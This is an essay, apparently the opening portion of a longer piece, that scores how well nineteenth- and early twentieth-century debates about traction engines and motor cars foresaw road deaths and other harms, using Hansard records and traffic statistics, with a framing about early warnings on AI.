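# How well early debates about cars foresaw their real dangers, and what that says about early warnings on AI

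## What cars turned out to do, and how to score an old prediction

Between about 1865 and 1930, legislators, engineers, doctors, journalists and motorists argued over what engine-powered road vehicles would do to people, animals, road surfaces and towns. The argument began in Britain, over steam engines that hauled loads at little more than walking pace. By the 1920s it had spread to the United States, where motor vehicles killed about 20,000 people a year. People on both sides of today's dispute about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) cite this history, either to show that early warnings come true or to show that they look silly later. To check either claim, we need to know what cars actually did and have a rule for deciding when an old prediction was right.

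### The harms as now known

Crashes on the world's roads killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's newest figure, in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). No other cause kills as many people aged 5 to 29. More than half of all those killed were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle.

The Global Burden of Disease study, a research project that estimates causes of death worldwide, puts road deaths higher, at 1.34 million for 2023 (Adhiambo, 2026, *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually*). The difference in years explains little of the gap, because the WHO figure changes slowly and was still 1.19 million in the agency's May 2026 fact sheet, *Road traffic injuries*. Most of the gap must come from method. The same fact sheet places 92% of the deaths in low- and middle-income countries, where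 death registers are often patchy and statisticians have to estimate the deaths that went unrecorded.

*Car harm* (Miner, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that cars have killed 60 to 80 million people since the first crash deaths in the late nineteenth century, about as many as died in the two World Wars together. Crashes account for well over four-fifths of the total. The rest comes from traffic air pollution (6.3 to 9 million deaths) and lead (0.9 to 5.7 million, a range that shows how rough such estimates are). The paper also attributes 1 in 34 deaths worldwide to "automobility", meaning cars plus the roads, fuel supply, companies and policies that go with them.

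The total includes deaths caused by lorries, buses and motorcycles, so it is higher than the toll from cars alone. It leaves out the effects of noise, lack of exercise and climate change, so the full toll of motor traffic is higher still. The injury figures are even less certain. Miner and colleagues give 102 million a year, from an earlier edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, while the 2023 edition gives 50.9 million. Miner and colleagues deliberately leave out the benefits of cars, so their figures cannot settle whether the world would be better off without cars, though a warning about harm can be right either way.

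Their review lists several harms besides crashes. Traffic fumes and particles kill about 246,000 people a year, and lead from petrol, batteries and paint kills perhaps 120,000 more. Traffic noise raises blood pressure and spoils sleep, and a European Environment Agency report attributed 10,100 early deaths a year in 32 countries to it. Driving has replaced walking. About 48% of American children walked or cycled to school in the 1970s, and 10.7% did in 2017. Cars made it possible to build homes far from work, shops and schools, which strands anyone who cannot drive. Motor vehicles also burn about half of the world's oil, and the carbon dioxide they emit warms the climate.

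Anyone could see a crash, even when a country had only a few hundred cars. Most of the other harms became measurable only after there were millions of cars or decades of medical statistics.

### From traction engines to mass ownership

Parliament first worried about traction engines, or road locomotives, which were heavy steam engines that hauled loads or farm machinery on ordinary roads. It wrote its laws of 1861 and 1865 for them. The first car to run in Britain was a three-wheeled Benz imported in 1888, according to "The growth of motor traffic", a chapter of *Traffic in Towns*, the report on cars and cities that Colin Buchanan's team wrote for the British government in the 1960s. In 1896 Parliament exempted "light locomotives", soon called motor cars, from the older rules, and imports and home manufacture began in earnest.

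The United States had 4 cars in 1895 and 8,000 in 1900, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Automobile Registrations, Passenger Cars, Total for United States*. Britain has no such figure for 1900, so the politicians who first argued over the car there did not know how many there were. Owners did not have to register a car until 1 January 1904, and the minister responsible, Gerald Balfour, told the Commons that he knew of no earlier statistics (Hansard, 1905).

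The British figures below come from ministers' answers in Hansard for 1905, 1912, 1925 and 1931. The American figures come from a long series by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

| Year | Britain | United States, motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 29,976 cars and motorcycles, registered by 1 April | 55,290 |
| 1912 | 320,119 motor vehicles, of which 175,247 cars (includes Ireland) | 944,000 |
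| 1925 | about 1,510,000 motor vehicles, of which 580,000 private cars | 20,068,543 |
| 1930 | 1,056,214 private cars | 26,749,853 |

The British categories change from row to row, so the column shows rough totals but can't be used to calculate growth rates. The contrast with the United States is still clear. In 1904 the United States had almost twice as many motor vehicles as Britain, and in 1925 it had thirteen times as many. When the British debated cars before the First World War, only a minority used them, and Hansard records only 132,015 private car licences for the whole of 1913–14. During the American debates of the 1920s, millions of Americans were driving every day.

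### Counts and exposure rates

A count of deaths depends on both how dangerous driving is and how much people drive. An exposure rate separates the two by dividing the harm by the amount of use. The usual rate for roads is deaths per 100 million miles driven. In 1923, Americans drove about 85 billion miles and 17,870 people died, a rate of 21.02 deaths per 100 million miles.

Most people quote the rate from the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, rather than the government's. The Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives a rate of 18.65 in 1923 and 1.50 in 2021, a fall of 92%. Yearly deaths rose. The Council counts 4,200 in 1913, ten years before its mileage series begins, and 46,980 in 2021. The government's totals, which cover the same years as the rate, rose from 17,870 in 1923 to 43,230 in 2021.

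Some years from the FHWA series show how the two measures part company:

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 172 | 22.93 |
| 1909 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1923 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 15.12 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

Deaths have kept falling since. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, estimates 36,640 deaths for 2025, a rate of 1.10, in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* give 18,460 deaths and a rate of 1.12 for the first half of 2026. About twice as many Americans still die on the roads each year as in 1923, though Americans now drive nearly 39 times as far. At the 1923 death rate, the miles driven in 2024 would have led to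 about 690,000 deaths.

The earliest figures in these series are uncertain. The National Safety Council and the government give different death rates for 1923, and their counting rules don't explain the difference. The Council includes deaths off public roads and deaths up to a year after a crash, while the government now has a 30-day limit. That makes the Council's rate higher today (1.30 against 1.19 for 2024), but its rate for 1923 is lower. The most likely reason is that the two used different estimates of miles driven. According to the Council, 1923 was the first year for which anyone estimated mileage, so the government's figures back to 1900 must be later reconstructions. The death counts are uncertain too. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, had called a national Conference on Street and Highway Safety, and its statistics committee found that accurate and complete accident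 data were lacking in 1924. An error of 10 or 15% in the starting figure would make little difference to the long-term trend, a fall of more than 90%, but the uncertainty matters for claims about the years before 1923. If the reconstruction is roughly right, deaths per mile driven about doubled between 1904 and 1909, and a critic who said in 1909 that things were getting worse was correct by either measure.

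Deaths per mile driven is the most favorable measure of road safety. American road deaths per 100,000 people fell by 59%, from a peak of 30.8 in 1937 to 12.6 in 2024. Deaths per mile fell by 91% over the same years, a larger drop because people drove many more miles. Deaths per mile is also a poor measure of the danger to pedestrians, which comes from other people's driving.

In Britain, by contrast, deaths more than halved between 1926, when national figures begin, and 2010, even as the number of vehicles grew 23-fold, according to UK Parliament's *Look out in the blackout*. Worldwide, deaths fell 9% between 2011 and 2025 and deaths per head fell 21%, according to *WHO new data* from the road-safety charity iRAP. Whether a prediction that "deaths will rise" is right can therefore depend on the country and the period, since deaths may rise for fifty years before falling.

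### The verdicts

Suppose an American doctor published an article on the dangers of cars in 1910, when about 1,600 people a year were dying on the country's roads.

If the doctor wrote that within twenty years collisions would kill tens of thousands of people a year, the prediction is *accurate* because it gets the harm, the cause and the order of magnitude right. The true figure for 1930 was 31,204, so a forecast of 15,000 would pass and one of 3,000 would not.

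A prediction is *misdirected* if it is right about the harm but wrong about the cause, the culprit or the remedy. This would be the case if the doctor foresaw those deaths but blamed them on hired chauffeurs and wanted to prevent them by taking chauffeurs off the road.

A warning or remedy is *premature* when it is right but comes long before the harm is large or the remedy is workable. For example, the doctor might have asked for a device that brakes by itself when a child steps into the road, decades before any engineer could build one.

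A *false alarm* is a prediction of a harm that did not happen and would not have happened even if people had ignored the warning. If the doctor had written that the rush of air at 40 miles an hour would suffocate drivers, that would have been a false alarm.

A real harm counts as *missed* only if nobody in the debate named it. For example, the harm to people's hearts once they stopped walking counts as missed if neither the doctor nor anyone who answered the article mentioned it.

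Some dangers were real but later went away. The standard example is horses bolting at the sight or sound of an engine, which stopped being a problem once few horses were left on the road. Such a danger is a *temporary hazard*. It needs its own name because modern readers, who have never seen a street full of horses, will tend to mistake accurate warnings from the 1890s for false alarms.

Each prediction in a speech gets its own verdict, so one speech can have several. The choice between "accurate" and "premature" will sometimes be subjective, because it depends on how soon somebody could have acted. The verdicts apply only to the predictions and not to the people who made them, since a careful speaker with no statistics could get the scale of the danger badly wrong and a crank could get it right by luck.

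### How scoring goes wrong

People remember and repeat a funny line even when the number in it is doubtful. In 1939 the King's surgeon complained in the *British Medical Journal* about the wartime blackout, which had dimmed headlights and put out street lamps. He wrote that by scaring the country into a blackout, the German air force could kill 600 Britons a month without taking off. The UK Parliament history of road accidents quotes him. But in 1940, the worst year on record, 9,169 people died on British roads, or about 760 a month. If the blackout caused 600 of those monthly deaths, then without it fewer than 2,000 people would have died that year, a level Britain first reached in 2010. He was writing a year earlier, about the first months of the blackout, so his figure may have been more accurate then.

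The same filter applies to predictions. Later writers are more likely to quote a colonel who expected the end of civilisation than a magistrate who thought that cars would probably kill a fair number of children. A scorer who starts from anthologies will conclude that the early critics were hysterical. Correcting for this is tedious, because the scorer has to read the original debate, including the dull speeches, and check that the quotations are real.

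The opposite problem arises when people heed a warning and so prevent what it predicted, and this affects every study of alleged false alarms. In 1966, 7,985 people died on British roads, the peacetime record. If someone had warned that year that the toll would soon pass 10,000, the warning would look like a false alarm judged by the outcome alone, because the toll never got that high. But Britain had introduced a general 70 mph limit in 1965, and it added a drink-driving limit in 1967 and made front-seat belts compulsory in 1983, while engineers improved both roads and cars. The warning may have been right about where deaths were heading in 1966.

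One way to check whether a warning helped prevent the harm it predicted is to look at places where people acted less or not at all. The WHO figures allow a crude comparison. Since 2011, road deaths have fallen 36% in its European region and risen 17% in its African region, though the two regions differ in many ways besides their traffic laws. Anyone could defend a failed prediction by saying that people heeded it, so whoever makes that claim should have to name the measure people took, show that it came after the warning and before the harm was due, and give some reason to think it could have had such a large effect.

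No event could refute predictions such as "the motor car will prove a curse" or "the motor car will transform our lives." Even a prediction that sounds definite may be impossible to score if it doesn't specify a measure. Suppose an American said in 1923 that the slaughter on the roads would get worse. By the number of deaths, this was true for the next half-century, with interruptions during the Depression and the war. By deaths per mile, it was already false in 1924, when the rate fell from 21.02 to 17.55. Unless the speaker said which was meant, a scorer could use official statistics to justify either verdict, so the prediction should get none. Filling in the missing details from what happened later would make it look more accurate than it was.

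## Road engines in Parliament, 1865 to 1896

The members of Parliament who promoted the Locomotives Act of 1865 wanted more engines on the roads. Most people know it as the Red Flag Act, because it made someone with a red flag walk ahead of every engine. No petrol car existed in 1865, although the Act has a reputation as a panicky law against cars.

### What the 1865 Act replaced

Parliament first considered traction engines as a question about tolls. In one experiment, engines hauled coal from a colliery into Manchester, but the tolls were so high that they almost stopped the traffic. Sir George Lewis, the Home Secretary, objected to an 1859 Bill that dealt with the problem. According to Hansard, he thought the trials had been too small, and the Board of Trade's engineer doubted that anyone had enough experience to judge. A supporter replied that engines had run through Manchester and Liverpool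 at the busiest hours without doing any damage. Government spokesmen were still complaining of a lack of evidence in 1873 and 1896.

In 1861 Parliament settled the tolls and gave the government broad power over the engines themselves. Under section 5 of the *Locomotive Act 1861*, a Secretary of State could ban a type of engine from every highway in the country if it wore out the roads or was dangerous or merely inconvenient to the public. He could also ban or restrict engines in a single district.

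Sir George Grey, who was Home Secretary by 1865, told the Commons that he had never banned engines anywhere, but had confined them to the night in several districts, usually from ten or eleven o'clock until six or seven in the morning. For farmers this was nearly as bad as a ban, because steam ploughing and threshing engines had to move constantly from farm to farm. Lord Kinnaird, who had two engines and farms five miles apart, told the Lords that he would have to give the engines up if he could move them only at night, because it was so hard to get one into a field in the dark. Hansard records the Earl of Hardwicke, who took the Bill through the Lords, as saying that local appeals to the Home Secretary had "almost entirely put a stop to" a valuable form of haulage.

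The 1865 Act replaced this power with fixed national rules. The table shows how the main rules changed over the period.

| | 1861 | 1865 | 1878 (England) | 1896, light locomotives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, country and town | 10 and 5 mph | 4 and 2 mph | 4 and 2 mph | 14 mph, or less by regulation |
| Minimum crew | 2 | 3 | 3 | No special rule |
| Person walking ahead | None | At least 60 yards, with red flag | At least 20 yards, no flag | None |
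| Main power to restrict use | Home Secretary, anywhere | Local authorities, in towns | Counties, by byelaw | Local Government Board |

An engine owner's speed limit fell by more than half. He also had to employ a third man and could no longer sound the whistle or blow off steam on the road. In return, he could travel by day in districts where the Home Secretary had allowed engines only at night, and he could run an engine two feet wider and two tons heavier than before without special permission.

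The Red Flag Act's fiercest opponents were those who worried most about safety, and they thought it too lax. The Earl of Carnarvon complained that the Bill removed some of the most valuable safeguards in the old law, and Viscount Melville had considered moving to reject it outright. In the Commons, a member named Greenwood tried to stop it at the last stage. According to Hansard for 15 May 1865, he expected "the greatest possible injury" if engines could travel over every kind of road.

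### Sixty yards, more or less

Hansard for 26 April 1865 shows that the Commons spent much of its time on the man who was to walk in front of a road engine. The Bill required him to be "not less than" sixty yards ahead. Fellowes wanted a hundred yards. Sir William Miles answered that the driver would often lose sight of a man that far off, and Bentinck wanted him immediately in front of the engine. Sir John Shelley said that at a hundred yards the man might as well be in the next parish, and moved to change "not less than" to "not more than". Sir Baldwin Leighton suspected that an attendant who didn't have to walk ahead would spend the journey chatting with the man on the engine. The House accepted Shelley's change by 90 votes to 32, then kept sixty yards by 73 to 35.

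The distance mattered because it determined how much warning people had. At 4 mph an engine takes about half a minute to cover sixty yards, which is plenty of time for someone leading a cart. But John Hardy was thinking of a carriage driven fast down a narrow lane. At 10 mph, the carriage would meet the engine about nine seconds after passing the walking man. Shelley's amendment meant that even this warning was no longer guaranteed. Carnarvon pointed out in the Lords that a man five or ten yards ahead would now satisfy the law.

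The Lords sent the Bill to a select committee on which Carnarvon sat. The final Act restored the distance of "not less than Sixty Yards" and required the man to carry "a Red Flag constantly displayed", as quoted in Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*. Nobody had mentioned a flag in the Commons committee or in the Lords' opening debate, where Carnarvon described a man signalling with his hand. The flag, the most famous part of the law, was therefore a late addition, most likely made by the select committee.

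### Horses, lanes, bridges and smoke

The main fear was that engines would frighten horses. Even Hardwicke, who was promoting the Bill, admitted that engines greatly alarmed them. In 1873 Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson said from experience in Essex that it was hard to get spirited horses past a huge, noisy engine in a twisting lane. Henley had taken the opposite view in 1865, arguing that high-bred horses had the pluck to go ahead and low-bred ones took fright.

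The replies also came from experience. Wykeham Martin said that engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years, and he had a certificate from the municipal authorities that there had been no accidents. Around Leamington and Warwick, where there were many hunting horses, he knew of only one accident, which happened as an engine crossed a bridge. Colonel Sykes thought that horses shied more at roadside heaps of stones, and at the men breaking them, than at engines. The Earl of Caithness said he had driven an engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groat's without frightening a single horse. When a horse did take alarm, he blamed the carter, who typically seized its head and shook it hard.

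Most of these men liked engines, and so did most of the experts whom Parliament consulted. A member complained in 1877 that 12 of the 15 witnesses before the select committee of 1873 had an interest in making or promoting them. But the same committee found that even hostile witnesses admitted that horses soon got used to the sight and sound of engines, which is better evidence because it went against their own case. Caithness conceded that the danger was real and approved of having a man sixty yards ahead. The fear was justified in 1865, but the replies were right that horses were getting used to engines, so frightened horses count as a *temporary hazard*.

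Fellowes correctly predicted that engines would block narrow lanes. An engine could be nine feet wide and a lane only twelve or fourteen, which left at most five feet for anyone coming the other way. He proposed banning engines from roads less than twenty feet wide, but lost because the ban would have kept them out of much of Devon and Somerset. Wykeham Martin said that an engine could at least back out of a lane, which a team of horses could not do. Greenwood asked how it could do so with four or five trucks behind it.

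The warnings about roads and bridges were also well founded, at least for heavy engines. Bromley Davenport described one that broke through the surface about every fifty yards for eight miles and did £100 of damage. In 1877 another speaker said that upkeep on one road had risen from £23 a mile to £119 after an engine began to use it, and on another from £35 to more than £300. Others insisted that broad wheels improved the surface by rolling it flat. That may have been true of good roads in dry weather, but in 1896 a member of a new select committee on traction engines reported that evidence had convinced the committee that ten-ton engines often did great damage to country roads and bridges, even at low speed. Much of the dispute was about who should pay, since tolls were disappearing and the cost fell on local ratepayers.

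Carnarvon objected to smoke because an engine might puff it into the face of a spirited horse, so his objection concerned the same temporary hazard. In 1877 a member who lived for part of each year in a Yorkshire manufacturing town worried about people too. He imagined engines in the streets at all hours, puffing smoke over passers-by. He identified a nuisance that would grow with traffic, but he didn't mention illness, so his warning doesn't count as a prediction of the deaths that traffic fumes now cause.

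### Warnings about deaths

Fatal accidents had already happened by 1865, when Grey mentioned them in passing, without a number, as one reason to keep some control over engines in narrow lanes. The clearest warnings came later, when a member named Cawley proposed raising the speed limits to 8 mph in the country and 5 mph in towns.

On 23 April 1873, Home Secretary Henry Bruce objected that Cawley's Bill would let an engine go at 8 mph through a populous village whose streets were "the ordinary playground of the children" (Hansard). He also said that no government department could supply the information needed to settle the matter. Selwin-Ibbetson feared "a history of accidents" that would bring him back to the House to ask for new laws. Cawley withdrew the Bill in return for an inquiry.

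The member who complained of smoke in 1877 went further than either of them. He described crowds of men, women and children walking for miles between home and factory, often in the dark, along streets they would have to share with engines. He responded to the claim that there would only be an engine here and there by arguing that trade had grown enormously since 1861 and that nobody could say what "this seeming small beginning" might lead to.

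Because Parliament kept the low limits, no one can know what faster traction engines would have done in those villages. But both men described someone driving too fast through a street where others were walking, which is how vehicles later killed large numbers of people. Neither gave a figure, and the large toll came decades later from a different kind of vehicle, so their warnings were *premature*. The 1877 speaker deserves some extra credit for reasoning from growth in the number of engines, when most of his colleagues argued from how many they had met themselves.

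### The end of the flag

By 1877 the flag had few supporters. Colonel Chaplin, whose Bill the Commons was debating that year, called it useless and said that evidence before the select committee showed that it frightened horses "to a considerable extent". If he was right, the flag was causing some of the harm it was meant to prevent. Another member, Beach, replied that the man carrying it held it up only to signal to people approaching and did not wave it as they passed (Hansard, 20 June 1877). A third said that it had often been reduced to a coloured rag on a little stick. Chaplin proposed replacing it with a hatband marked "Locomotive" in white letters, which the same member dismissed as "mere playing".

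Chaplin withdrew his Bill, but in 1878 the government passed its own. In England the person on foot now had to walk at least twenty yards ahead and help with horses if necessary, and the national law no longer required a flag. Some counties kept the flag in their byelaws, though they had no power to do so. The new Act kept the speed limits and the crew of three. At twenty yards, a carriage coming the other way at 10 mph would have about three seconds' warning, a third of what the 1865 rule had given. Parliament evidently thought by then that horses and drivers could manage with less warning.

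The national flag rule lasted thirteen years in England and ended years before any petrol car ran there. By 1896 politicians had forgotten this. In April Lord Harris, who spoke for the government in the Lords, said that the courts required a man with a flag forty yards ahead of a motor tricycle. In June Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge of the Bill (not the colonel of 1877), told the Commons that the man had to wave a red flag at twenty yards. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* corrects the same mistake in later histories and describes a policeman who knew the law better. In January 1896 he stopped William Arnold, who was driving a Benz in Kent at about 8 mph, and told him that he should have had a crew of three, with one of them walking in front, but didn't ask for a flag. Arnold paid over £4 in fines and costs.

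### Light locomotives, 1896

The law applied to Arnold because it defined a locomotive as anything propelled by steam "or other mechanical power". The 1896 Bill took light vehicles out of that definition. Harris admitted on 23 April (Hansard) that the government was legislating "somewhat in the dark", since Britain had almost no experience of such machines. His Bill set no fixed speed limit, though he did see a danger in speed. He defended a ban on trailers partly because a trailer might swing into other vehicles at a corner.

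In May the Lords removed one of the Bill's few safety provisions, a fine for negligent driving. Harris argued that the ordinary law on negligent and furious driving would cover the new vehicles too (Hansard, 19 May).

The Commons debate of 30 June was mostly about money. Seven of the ten speakers in Hansard raised damage to roads or bridges, or the cost of maintaining them. Humphreys Owen imagined loads of twelve tons on country roads. Dr Tanner said that a £250 machine would break down in a fortnight and could do £500 of damage to a road, though he seems to have been joking. By then the Bill's weight limit had risen from two tons to four. Parliament eventually settled on three, so members acted on some of this worry.

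Daly feared that cars would do away with horse breeding in Ireland. He was right about working horses but not about racehorses, which Ireland still breeds in large numbers. Anthony Mundella, who chaired a committee on petroleum, thought the rules on petroleum needed attention whether or not cars used it. Harris had already called it an explosive, and the Act let a Secretary of State regulate its storage and use. Neither man predicted how many fires there would be, so their accuracy on this point can't be scored.

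Four speakers mentioned safety, all briefly. Humphreys Owen wanted a speed limit and a second person in charge of the heavier vehicles, and Henry Hobhouse asked the House to keep proper safeguards. R. B. Martin hoped the Bill would bring London a safe means of transport. Mundella had seen cars running in France with great "freedom from accident". His report was probably truthful, but it covered only a few cars and, like the certificate from Rochester, was weak evidence of how safe a million cars would be.

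A month later the Commons did debate speed. Luttrell proposed a limit of 14 mph, and his reasoning exposed the flaw in what Harris had told the Lords in May. He argued that policemen judged furious driving largely by how hard the horse was working, so a man who whipped a slow horse up to 10 mph looked more reckless than one driving a fast horse at 12. A car ran as smoothly at one speed as at another, so a policeman had no such sign to judge by. In the same debate, recorded in Hansard for 30 July, several members asked for 10 mph instead, and Frederick Banbury pointed out that country roads had sharp corners. Sir James Fergusson replied that coaches used to go faster than 10 mph and that cars could stop more easily. Flavin suggested a limit midway between 10 and 14 mph.

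The final Act, printed in vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, kept Luttrell's figure and also required a lamp at night and a bell or similar device. When the Bill returned to the Lords in August, Harris explained that several peers had thought it dangerous to have no limit at all, according to Hansard.

These members were right that speed would be a danger, but their warning was *premature* because the country had hardly any cars. Crashes do not count as *missed*, since the members named the danger, but nobody in these debates suggested that cars might kill hundreds of people a year.

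Collections of foolish fears about technology often include another warning from 1896, that the driver of a horseless carriage must pay more attention because he lacks "the intelligence of the horse in shaping his path". Quartz's *People have been worrying for more than a century that self-driving cars* credits it to an unnamed contributor to a British scientific journal and presents it as a claim that cars were inherently less safe than carriages. Pessimists Archive's *Horses Were Self Driving* names the writer as Alfred Sennett but takes the words from the *New York Times* of 1928, so the wording is at best second-hand.

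If the attribution is right, the writer was not hostile to cars. Alembic Rare Books' *Carriages Without Horses Shall Go* describes Sennett as an engineer who argued in 1896 that cars would become a major form of transport. The remark is sensible, because a horse will usually avoid a wall or another horse while its driver looks elsewhere, and a car of 1896 would not. The writer was *accurate* about the extra demand on drivers but did not forecast how many people would die when drivers failed to meet it.

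Sennett took his book's title from a Victorian verse passed off as a fifteenth-century prophecy. The next line, which says that accidents will "fill the world with woe", predicted the death toll better than anything the Commons heard that summer, but the verse also predicted that the world would end in 1881.

### Did the laws hold back the British car?

Politicians in 1896 thought the law had held back Britain's motor industry. Harris said, in Hansard for 23 March, that it prevented the use "and consequently the manufacture" of light locomotives. Henry Chaplin told the Commons that foreigners held the main patents, and Mundella said legislation had also handicapped Britain in electricity and the telephone. A newspaper report of January 1896, preserved in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, described a motor show at Tunbridge Wells where the only English carriage was the clumsiest and the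 rest were French. The organisers had to hold the show on damp grass because the law kept the vehicles off the road.

The laws could plausibly have held back cars, since few people would buy one that could go no faster than a man walking and needed a crew of three, and a maker could hardly test one on the road. But the ministers who said this were promoting a Bill, and their argument applies only to a short period. The laws of 1865 and 1878 could not affect petrol cars until they were invented, and even in the 1890s companies made only small numbers of them. The rules had also not stopped the industry they were written for. Colonel Chaplin told the House in 1877 that, according to every manufacturer, the use of traction engines had grown faster in the previous five years than ever before.

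Worcester People and Places' *The Horseless Carriage* (2023) blames the 1865 Act and a Parliament full of horse-loving landowners for holding back road vehicles, but adds that successful railways and cheap coal made Britain slower to take up the internal combustion engine. Opposition to steam coaches began before any of these Acts. A speaker in 1877 recalled that when a steam coach carried passengers near Glasgow in 1834 or 1835, the road's trustees raised the tolls and then covered the surface with broken stone, which shattered the coach's wheels every day.

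Any lasting damage from the old law should have shown in the years after 1896. In 1904 the United States had almost twice as many motor vehicles as Britain, but it also had roughly twice as many people, so ownership per head was about the same. Many of the British cars were imports, though, so the law may have set manufacturers back more than drivers. It probably deprived British makers of several years of practice in the 1890s, but it is much harder to blame for what happened to the industry after that.

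### The first deaths

The Irish scientist Mary Ward was killed on 31 August 1869 when she fell from a steam carriage at Parsonstown, now Birr, and a wheel ran over her. Popular histories often name her as the first person killed by a motor vehicle, but she may instead be the first victim whose name is widely known. Grey had told the Commons of fatal accidents with road engines in 1865, and the Glasgow coach went out of service when its boiler blew out and, according to the speaker of 1877, killed all the passengers. The 1865 Act was written to protect people who met an engine on the road, so it did little for passengers like Ward.

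On 17 August 1896, a car giving demonstration rides struck and killed Bridget Driscoll in the grounds of the Crystal Palace in south London. She is usually described as the first pedestrian in Britain killed by a petrol car. The new Act had received royal assent three days earlier but did not take effect until November.

Many retellings add that the coroner at her inquest hoped such a thing would never happen again, and they present this as one of history's worst predictions. The wording varies between versions, and the remark is best treated as unconfirmed. Even if he said it, he was expressing a hope, as a coroner might after any accident, so it can't be judged as a prediction.

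## Speed and number plates in Britain, 1903 to 1934

In 1896 Parliament limited cars to 14 mph, and the Local Government Board, the department that oversaw local councils, cut this to 12. The limit lasted seven years, and by the end hardly anyone defended it. Cars had become far faster. On 19 May 1903, according to Hansard, the Earl of Wemyss told the Lords that some could reach 60, 80 or even 90 mph, and that "the great lawbreaker" was the Prime Minister, Arthur Balfour.

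The government wanted to scrap the general speed limit and punish reckless driving instead. Its opponents wanted a new limit that drivers would have to obey. Both sides claimed to be protecting the public, and some of them used figures to try to show how dangerous cars were.

### Accidents and the number of cars

On 30 April 1903 Lord Lamington asked the government for a national return of accidents in which cars had hurt members of the public or damaged their property. According to Hansard, he warned that comparing total car accidents with total carriage accidents would mislead, because carriages far outnumbered cars. He believed a proper return would show cars to be a danger "out of proportion to any other form of traffic".

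This was an argument about exposure rates, made twenty years before anyone estimated how many miles Americans drove. Lamington had no figures to support it. He cited a once-quiet parish where people now lived in terror every summer, and suburban Londoners who no longer dared to go out in their carriages.

Lord Belper, replying for the Home Office, refused to produce the return. The Home Office would have to write to every police authority in the kingdom, and the total would still be too low because nobody had to report car accidents to the police. He gave figures only for the Metropolitan Police District, which covered most of greater London, where the police knew of 40 people injured by cars in 1902 and none killed. Lamington let the matter drop.

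On 4 August a motorist in the Commons used the same figure of zero to argue the opposite. According to Hansard, he called the car "the safest vehicle using the roads to-day". He said a motoring journal had counted about 7,000 people killed or injured by horse-drawn vehicles in eight or nine months, and he insisted that cars did less harm even in proportion to their numbers.

He gave no numbers of cars or carriages, so nobody could check this. The journal's figure works out at about 10,000 victims a year, or 250 times the London figure for cars. If both counts covered the same area, each car was more dangerous than each carriage only if carriages outnumbered cars by more than 250 to one. But he did not say what area the journal's figure covered, and the police count for cars was incomplete.

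The count of zero deaths was weak evidence too. Even if cars killed two Londoners a year on average, about one year in seven would pass without a death by chance. An Irish MP who lived on one of London's busiest streets offered another explanation. By his account, cars looked safe partly because people there scattered whenever one came along, "as if before a charge of cavalry".

Lamington was right about method, but we can't check his claim that cars were already the most dangerous vehicles, because nobody in 1903 had the necessary figures for cars and carriages. He also predicted that motorists would build special roads for high speed. He was right about the roads, though the government built them, and Britain's first motorway opened in 1958.

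In the Lords on 17 July, another peer recalled Lord Rosebery's forecast that there would before long be three times as many cars, and concluded that the danger would triple. The number of registered motor vehicles rose about tenfold between 1904 and 1912. His assumption that danger grows in proportion to the number of cars can be tested over a longer period with American figures. From 1904 to 1930, the number of motor vehicles in the United States rose about 480-fold and yearly deaths about 180-fold. His rule overstated the rise in deaths but was a much better guide than London's zero, so his warning was *accurate*, if modest.

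London's motor buses killed two people in 1904, three in 1905 and 25 in 1906, which shows how quickly a reassuring count could go out of date. Bus companies were expanding their fleets rapidly, so the jump does not show that each bus had become more dangerous, but people crossing the street still faced more danger overall.

### A fixed limit or a judgement

The Bill of July 1903 abolished the general speed limit. According to The Spectator, the Bill's other main points were prison as well as fines for reckless driving, lower limits in some districts, and numbers on every car. On 17 July the Earl of Camperdown tried to restore a general limit, set at 20 mph, according to Hansard.

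Camperdown accepted that a limit of 12 mph was unreasonably low. But 20 mph was two-thirds higher, and he could not see why anyone needed to go faster on roads that weren't built for such speeds. He argued that without a limit, a driver who had an accident at 40 mph could tell the magistrates that the car had been under perfect control and that he thought the speed was safe. The magistrates had not been there and would have to rely on the evidence before them. With a fixed limit, he believed, they would not have to decide whether the speed had been safe.

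His supporters described where they expected people to get hurt. One spoke of lanes that joined main roads behind trees and high hedges, so that a fast driver could not see a cart or a walker coming out. Another described a crossroads near his house where the corners hid each road from the other until a driver had almost reached it. He pointed out that the law required elaborate precautions at level crossings on railways but none where two roads crossed.

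Lord Balfour of Burleigh, the Secretary for Scotland, replied for the government that no single speed limit could suit every road, since 10 mph might be reckless in one place and more than 20 harmless in another. He said drivers would also treat a maximum as a right, so that in practice it would become the minimum. His best argument was that the police would wait with their watches where speeding was easy to catch, usually on a clear road, and neglect the places where driving was dangerous at any speed.

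He read out a letter to *The Times* from the Chief Constable of Staffordshire, who thought it impossible to tell by eye whether a car was doing 18, 20 or 22 mph. Recklessness was much easier to prove. Camperdown lost by 111 votes to 14.

The government had a harder time in the Commons. Walter Long, the President of the Local Government Board, repeated the case on 4 August and said that most chief constables agreed with him. He described how a car had recently come round a corner and almost hit his horse. He said he could have testified that it was dangerous, but not how fast it was going. He added that police traps were useless because motorists learned where they were, drove past carefully and then made up the time.

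Motorists also complained about speed traps. The motorist who had called cars the safest vehicles said the police set them in the early morning on open roads such as the Hog's Back in Surrey, where a man could be fined for driving at twelve and a half miles an hour with nobody near him.

William Burdett-Coutts, the member for Westminster, pointed out that ministers and motorists said a policeman could not be trusted to time a car, yet proposed to let the same policeman judge what "reckless" meant. A speed limit at least gave him "a mathematical test". Parliament could also punish reckless driving at any speed and still set a maximum. Country members added that lonely lanes, unlike towns, had no policemen to see how people drove.

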